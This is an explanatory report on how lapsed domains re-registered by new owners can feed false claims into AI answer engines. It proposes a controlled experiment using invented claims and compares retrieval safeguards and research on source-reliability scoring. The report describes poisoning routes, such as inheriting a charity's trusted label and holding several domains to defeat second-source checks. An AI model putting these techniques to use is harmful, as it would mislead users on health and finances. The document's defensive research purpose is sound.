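An audit can find re-registered domains among an answer engine's sources, but only an experiment can show whether the engine cites them because of their old names or links. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which researchers re-registered a lapsed domain, posted a harmless false claim on it, and then asked answer engines about the claim.

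Some experiments have come close:

- Researchers posted about a made-up concept on websites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but most of the other topics failed, according to Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*.
- In February 2026 a technology journalist published a page on his own website that named him as the best in his profession at eating hot dogs. Netcraft describes how several major engines repeated this.
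- For Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, the company, which sells search marketing tools, invented a brand and published conflicting stories about it. Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode believed an article on the blogging site Medium over the brand's own list of questions and answers. They repeated the article's false founder and location.

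These experiments used websites that still belonged to their usual owners. In the Ahrefs test, the Medium article was both on a well-known website and written as an investigation, so it is unclear which of the two led the engines to favor it.

### A safer test with a new domain as control

To isolate the effect of the domain, researchers could publish nearly identical pages on a lapsed domain they have re-registered and on a control domain that nobody has held before. If an engine cites both equally often, the old domain gave no advantage.

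The claim should be about something that does not exist, so that nobody is harmed by believing it. For example, both pages could describe the Pellwick Medal, an invented prize for bell-ringing. One page says the 1987 winner was Ada Corran and the other says it was Tom Vell, and both people are invented too. The researchers ask each engine who won the medal that year. The name in the answer shows which page the engine used, even if it cites both or neither.

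One pair of domains would prove little, because the old domain might load faster or the name might suit the subject better. Suppose the researchers use 20 pairs, each with its own invented subject. They decide at random which of the two names goes on which domain, use the same template and hosting company, and publish both pages on the same day. They ask every question before publication, to confirm that the engines have no information about the subject, and then weekly for two months.

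With invented results, an engine mostly repeats the lapsed domain's claim in 12 pairs and the new domain's in 2. In the other 6 it uses neither page or shows no preference. If the domain made no difference, each of the 14 decided pairs would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2, in either direction, is:

2 × (91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ = 212 / 16,384 ≈ 1.3%

In 14 coin tosses, there are 91 ways to get 12 heads, 14 ways to get 13 and one way to get 14. A result this uneven would be good evidence that the lapsed domains had an advantage on that engine, but it wouldn't show whether the links, the name or something else was responsible.

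Comparing lapsed domains with new ones would not show whether the engine had detected the change of owner. An engine might discount the old links by half and still use the lapsed domain more often than a new one. The researchers could test for this by adding a third group of similar old domains whose original owners agree to publish the same kind of page. If the engines used those pages more often than the ones on lapsed domains, that would suggest they discount domains that have changed owners.

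An invented prize also makes it easier for the false page to be cited, because no other website contradicts it. The results would therefore be weak evidence about a subject like potassium, where health agencies have published warnings. Putting a false medical claim online to test this would be unethical, but researchers could use a closed collection of pages, where no patient would see the answers.

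The pages on the lapsed domains need further precautions, since people may still visit them in search of the former holder:

- The former holder, if it still exists, should agree in writing. The test should leave out domains that once served patients, people in crisis, bank customers or software.
- The home page and all old addresses should explain that the former holder has left and give its new address, if it has one. The invented page should have an address of its own.
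- The domain should have no mail server, forms, advertising or downloads, and the researchers should delete visitors' IP addresses.
- Both pages in a pair should carry the same short notice that their subject is invented. Some engines may then ignore them, but the notice affects both pages, so the comparison remains fair.

Because the invented page has a separate address, old links to particular pages don't lead to it, so the test may understate the advantage of a new holder who reuses the old addresses. A separate address is still preferable, because reusing an old one could send somebody who wants advice from a closed charity to a page about an imaginary medal.

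An ethics board should review the plan, and the researchers should publish the questions and analysis method in advance. When the test ends, they should remove the pages, tell the search companies and keep asking the questions until the invented names disappear from the answers. They should also keep renewing the lapsed domains or return them to their former holders, because otherwise the domains will lapse again with a few more links pointing to them.

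## Choosing safeguards for retrieval systems and domain holders

The operator of an answer engine can act on a re-registered domain when ranking its pages, when fetching them, when choosing which version to read, and when writing the answer. There is a safeguard for each of these points:

| Safeguard | Routes it closes | What it misses | Honest sites it harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount reputation from before a change of hands | Ranking through old backlinks | Pages the engine reaches without ranking them | Successors after a merger, and holders who lost a domain and registered it again |
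| Delay or flag newly registered domains | All four, until the delay ends | Domains that kept their creation date, and buyers who wait | New organisations |
| Answer from a snapshot that predates the change | Mainly followed links, recalled addresses and stored lists | Pages with no snapshot | New holders, whose own pages the engine ignores |
| Require an independent second source | All four, for the claims it covers | Several sites with one holder, and widespread errors | Small sites with information that nobody else publishes |

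The first and third safeguards work only if the operator detects that the domain has changed owners. The second needs a creation date, and the fourth needs neither.

### Discounting old reputation

To discount old reputation, the operator has to know when the domain earned it:

1. Store a date with every backlink, rating and human approval that counts in a domain's favour.
2. Look up the registration data regularly, and record a change of hands when the creation date moves forward or other evidence shows one.
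3. From then on, count only what the domain has earned since the change.

Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and colleagues (2026) use the term "ownership epoch" for the period in which one holder controls a domain. In *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, they studied services that link domains to things such as software packages or cryptocurrency wallets. Maven Central, a repository of Java software, checks who controls a domain only once, when a developer claims the matching name. About 15% of those names were claimed in an ownership epoch that has since ended. The proportion was 24% for a wallet-naming service that also checked once. That service's newer method checks at every use, so an outdated link lasts only minutes. A hospital assistant that relies on a nurse's approval from 2021 works like the services that check once.

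If checking a domain at every use is impractical, the operator can schedule checks around the anniversary of its registration. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found that domains mostly lapse just after an anniversary. Since deletion can take another 80 days, a sensible schedule is one check after each anniversary and another about three months later.

Reputation can also be a label. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the question by a fixed weight for its type of source. An organisation's report gets 0.70, a blog 0.50 and an unknown source 0.35. Suppose the salt company's page has a similarity of 0.80 and a kidney nurse's blog has 0.85:

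- With the charity's old label, the company's page scores 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56, ahead of the blog's 0.85 × 0.50 = 0.43.
- If the operator resets the label to "unknown" after the change of hands, the page scores 0.80 × 0.35 = 0.28 and drops behind the blog.

In a test with 120 health documents, the weights raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 48% to 72%. The share of planted false documents fell only from 32% to 28%, and those with a high-trust label were harder to suppress. A re-registered domain can get a high-trust label without anyone forging it.

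### Delaying newly registered domains

The engine looks up the domain's creation date when it first fetches a page. If the domain is younger than, say, 90 days, the engine holds the page back or labels it as new. The salt company registered the charity's domain on 12 March 2026, so a 90-day delay would have kept its page out of answers until 10 June. After that, the engine could use the page unless somebody had reviewed and rejected it by then.

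An old creation date should not earn a domain extra trust. In *CRED-1*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) looked up the ages of domains on lists of unreliable websites and found a median of 14 years. Their credibility score still gives older domains a small bonus, which a casino promoter could get by buying an old domain at an expiry auction.

The registration-date rule in *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* is part of LiMS, a system that protects a website from the outside files it loads. It works in four steps:

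1. A small program in the visitor's browser intercepts each request for a file.
2. It asks the website's server whether the address has passed the site's rules.
3. Another program on the server checks the rules in the background and stores the results for all visitors.
4. If an address fails a rule, the browser program blocks the request and the server records the failure for the administrator.

The registration-date rule fails every domain registered after a chosen cut-off, unless the administrator has put it on a list of exceptions.

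In simulated deployments on 450 websites, the system added 250 to 400 milliseconds to the median first page load, depending on the connection, and almost nothing to later loads. These figures exclude the time needed to run the rules.

To see how often the date rule would block legitimate links, the researchers examined archived home pages from ten dates over about a year. Only 85 of the 450 sites appeared in all ten. Of these, 45 never added a link to a domain newer than those they already linked to, and most of the others did so only occasionally. Some of the new domains were clearly legitimate, though. The US Postal Service linked to a site for parcel lockers 424 days after the site's domain was registered, and universal.com.do linked to a new service of its own after 14 days. A 30-day limit would have blocked the second link, and a two-year limit would have blocked both.

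These results suggest that the rule is practical for many websites. The researchers could not test how well it detects new attacks.

### Applying the rule to retrieved text

An answer engine would have to change the LiMS rule in several ways. The median website in the study loaded files from seven outside sources, few enough for an administrator to list exceptions. An engine constantly encounters domains that are new to it, so it is more like kottke.org, a long-running blog whose links to new sites followed no clear pattern in the study. A single cut-off date would block too much, so the engine should compare each domain's creation date with the date of the link or approval that led to it.

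The engine also has to check text it has already stored. LiMS acts when a browser requests a file, but the salt company's passages may have been in an index for months before anyone notices that the domain has a new owner. The operator then has to delete them.

Wrongly excluded pages are also harder to notice in an answer engine than wrongly blocked scripts are in LiMS. A blocked script may stop part of a page from working, which leads the administrator to investigate. An answer still reads smoothly when the engine has dropped a page, so the engine should log excluded pages and tell the user if it has left out the only source on a subject.

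The LiMS server checks a file separately from the visitor's browser, so a hostile site could send them different versions. This weakness would matter less for an answer engine, which can check the same copy that it gives to the model.

*What Gets Measured Gets Managed* also proposes a rule against unpopular domains, but that rule would be a poor choice for health questions. For example, the child-protection charity Childhelp linked to a separate domain for its hotline, and that domain took more than ten months to enter a list of the million most popular sites.

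### Answering from an older snapshot

If the engine follows a 2018 article's link to the charity's potassium page, it can read a snapshot instead of the live page:

1. Find the date of the change of hands.
2. Choose the snapshot closest to the date of the link, as an auditor would when repairing a reference.
3. Give the model the text with its date and a note that the former holder has gone.
4. Search for a newer source on the same question.

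The last step matters because old advice may now be wrong. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) found that a publication date is not enough to show whether information still applies, and that no single age limit suits all questions. For example, a 2022 warning about potassium is probably still useful, but the charity's 2022 helpline number is not.

The engine should use the snapshot only when somebody meant to refer to the old page. If a user asks for the opening hours of a vegan bakery whose domain once belonged to a nursery, answering from a snapshot of the nursery's site would be wrong and unfair to the bakery. The former holder may also have removed a page deliberately, for example because it contained a mistake or a patient's name.

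### Requiring an independent second source

The engine can look for a second source before repeating a claim that could harm someone's finances or health. If it finds none, it can attribute the claim to the one site or leave it out. This works even if nobody has noticed that a domain has a new owner, so it is the best protection against domains that kept their creation date when they changed owners.

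Two websites that make the same claim may have the same holder. The salt company could re-register a second charity's domain and publish its claim there in different words. Public registration data seldom include the holder's name, and the two domains can use different registrars and hosts. Some groups, such as Sable Squirrel, hold thousands of domains. An operator can look for shared name servers, advertising accounts, page templates and registration dates. None of these proves that two domains have the same holder, since unrelated customers of one web agency may share name servers, advertising accounts and templates.

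Sites with different holders can also rely on the same source, as when two newspapers reprint a press release. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao, all of which had passed an automatic check for correctness. In 33.2% of them, several cited addresses led back to the same source. The engine therefore has to check both who holds each domain and where each site got the claim.

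*MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated method that compares claims from different pages and accepts them only if they mostly agree and come from enough different domain names. Otherwise the model answers from memory. When half the retrieved passages contained planted errors, the method raised GPT-4o-mini's average factuality score from 54% to 83%. But anybody with enough domains can meet the requirement, and Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated false claims may look trustworthy. The method also rejected the sources for about 13% of questions when the retrieved passages were clean.

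*Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes a stricter check that compares the author, the AI model and the original source behind each claim. In one test, the two supposedly independent sources were English Wikipedia and Simple English Wikipedia, which belong to the same foundation, so the study relies more on another test that used physics books by different authors and publishers.

### Reliability scores and new holders

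Other recent retrieval methods give each source or document a reliability score. None of those below appears to model a change of hands, so the effect of one depends on where the score comes from:

- **Fixed lists.** *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) looks up each domain in an existing table of trust scores. A re-registered domain keeps its old score until somebody updates the table. Domains that are not in the table get zero, so a good new charity scores no better than a fraud.
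- **Search rank.** Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, look for the largest group of documents that don't contradict one another and give preference to those that rank high. They assume that an attacker will find it hard to reach the top ranks.
- **Past accuracy.** Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, put test questions to each source and compare its answers with a weighted majority. They do this before the system goes into use, so the score describes the holder at that time.
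- **User feedback.** *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) adjusts a running score as users respond to answers. A new holder who inherits a high score would lose it gradually, after misleading some of those users.

Old backlinks weaken the assumption about search rank. In one experiment by Shen and colleagues, a malicious document survived the filter for 0.8% of questions when it was at rank 50 and for 61.4% when it was at rank 1.

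Hwang and colleagues come closest to addressing this problem. They warn that a reliable source may suddenly spread false information, for instance after an account is hacked, and suggest updating reliability scores continuously. A change of domain ownership would be a good time to start scoring from scratch, because the earlier answers came from the previous owner.

Asking a language model to rate a domain does not solve this problem. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) gives the example of migrationcenter.co.uk, which a fact-checking organisation rates as low-credibility. A Llama model misjudged the site after inferring from its name that it offered immigration and visa services. The name northmoorkidney.example could mislead a model in the same way.

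### Filtering 1,000 cited domains

Suppose an answer engine has cited 1,000 domains, and 20 of them have changed hands. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The operator starts with a date filter that flags every domain registered in the past two years. It catches 14 of the 20. Of the other six, three kept their old creation dates through expiry auctions and three were re-registered more than two years ago. The filter also wrongly flags 49 domains. Of these, 45 had never been registered before, and 4 belong to organisations that lost their domain and registered it again.

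Next, a content check compares each of the 63 flagged domains with an older snapshot and drops the flag unless the subject has changed. That clears the 45 new names, which have no older site, and two of the four recovered domains. But it also clears four domains that have changed hands, because one has no snapshot and three, including the salt company's, are still about their old subject. This leaves the operator with 12 flagged domains, 10 of which have changed hands.

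Two other filters give different results:

| Filter | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered in the past two years | 14 | 6 | 49 |
| The same, followed by the content check | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Creation date later than the oldest snapshot or link | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Either a later creation date or a change of subject | 18 | 2 | 31 |

The third filter is the best starting point. It catches the salt company, and only 4 of its 20 flags are wrong. It misses the three auctioned domains and the domain with no snapshot or old link. The last filter also catches two of the auctioned domains, but adds 27 false alarms. That may be worth it for medical questions if a person reviews the flags, but not if the engine blocks every flagged domain automatically.

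The content check is more useful for deciding what to do with a flagged domain. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhou, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives four options for pages whose publisher may have an interest in the answer: pass the page, keep it and disclose the interest, exclude it, or send it for review. The engine could pass the bakery's page when the question is about cakes. It could keep the salt company's page in an answer about which products exist, with a note that the company sells one and took over the domain in 2026. It should exclude that page when the question is whether salt substitutes are safe.

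Excluding pages freely can discard much of the evidence. Zhou and colleagues had reviewers score the publishers' interests on 200 real pages, then simulated a filter based on those scores. The filter kept 62% of the evidence, weighted by search rank, at the middle setting and 46% at a stricter one. They did not test whether the answers improved.

### Retiring a domain

The holder can prevent all of this by keeping the domain. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* cites an analytics company that shut down its service in 2014. Its domain expired and criminals re-registered it. More than 40 online shops were still loading the company's script, which the criminals now used to steal customers' card numbers. Security researchers reported this in 2022. A ten-year renewal in 2014 would have kept the criminals from registering the domain until 2024.

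An organisation that is closing or changing its name has three main options:

| Option | How long it protects readers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Renew for as long as possible | Up to ten years at a time | Somebody has to be there to renew again |
| Transfer to a successor or an archive | As long as the new holder keeps renewing | The new holder may close, sell the domain or forget it |
| Closing notice with redirects | As long as somebody renews the domain and hosts the notice | It gives no protection once the domain lapses |

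A closing notice has to be combined with either a long renewal or a transfer of the domain. For a charity that is dissolving, a transfer is usually better, because there may be nobody left to receive the renewal notices in year ten. A university library or a larger charity in the same field could take the domain. The transfer agreement should specify who pays, forbid a sale and name another organisation to take over if the first one closes.

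Renewal prices depend on the domain ending and the registrar, and a low first-year price is a poor guide to later ones. So and colleagues paid an average of $7.29 each for the 201 domains they registered in 2019. At a hypothetical $20 a year, ten years of renewals would cost $200, far less than the new owner of Infoblox's lapsed domain asked for.

IP Twins' *Combatting Fake Information in AI-Search Results* advises companies to keep renewing every domain they have used and to redirect old addresses to current ones. It notes that ChatGPT sometimes refers people to domains that have new owners or that anyone could register. IP Twins benefits from this advice because it sells domain services, but Digitaloft's examples of charities' former domains support the advice.

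Before the kidney charity closed, its trustees could have retired the domain like this:

1. List everything that uses the domain, including mailboxes, logins, scripts on other sites and contact addresses in public databases.
2. Move those accounts to another domain, so that nobody can later reset a password through an old mailbox.
3. Save the important pages in two unrelated web archives.
4. Ask the hospital and other important sites to update their links.
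5. Transfer the domain to the successor, together with the old pages and the right to publish them.
6. Put up a notice with the closing date, the successor's name and a link to the archived site.
7. Redirect each old page to its closest replacement, such as a health agency's advice on potassium.

If an old page has no replacement, its address should return the closing notice with status code 410, which means the page is permanently gone. Redirecting all such addresses to a home page would hide the loss from link checkers.
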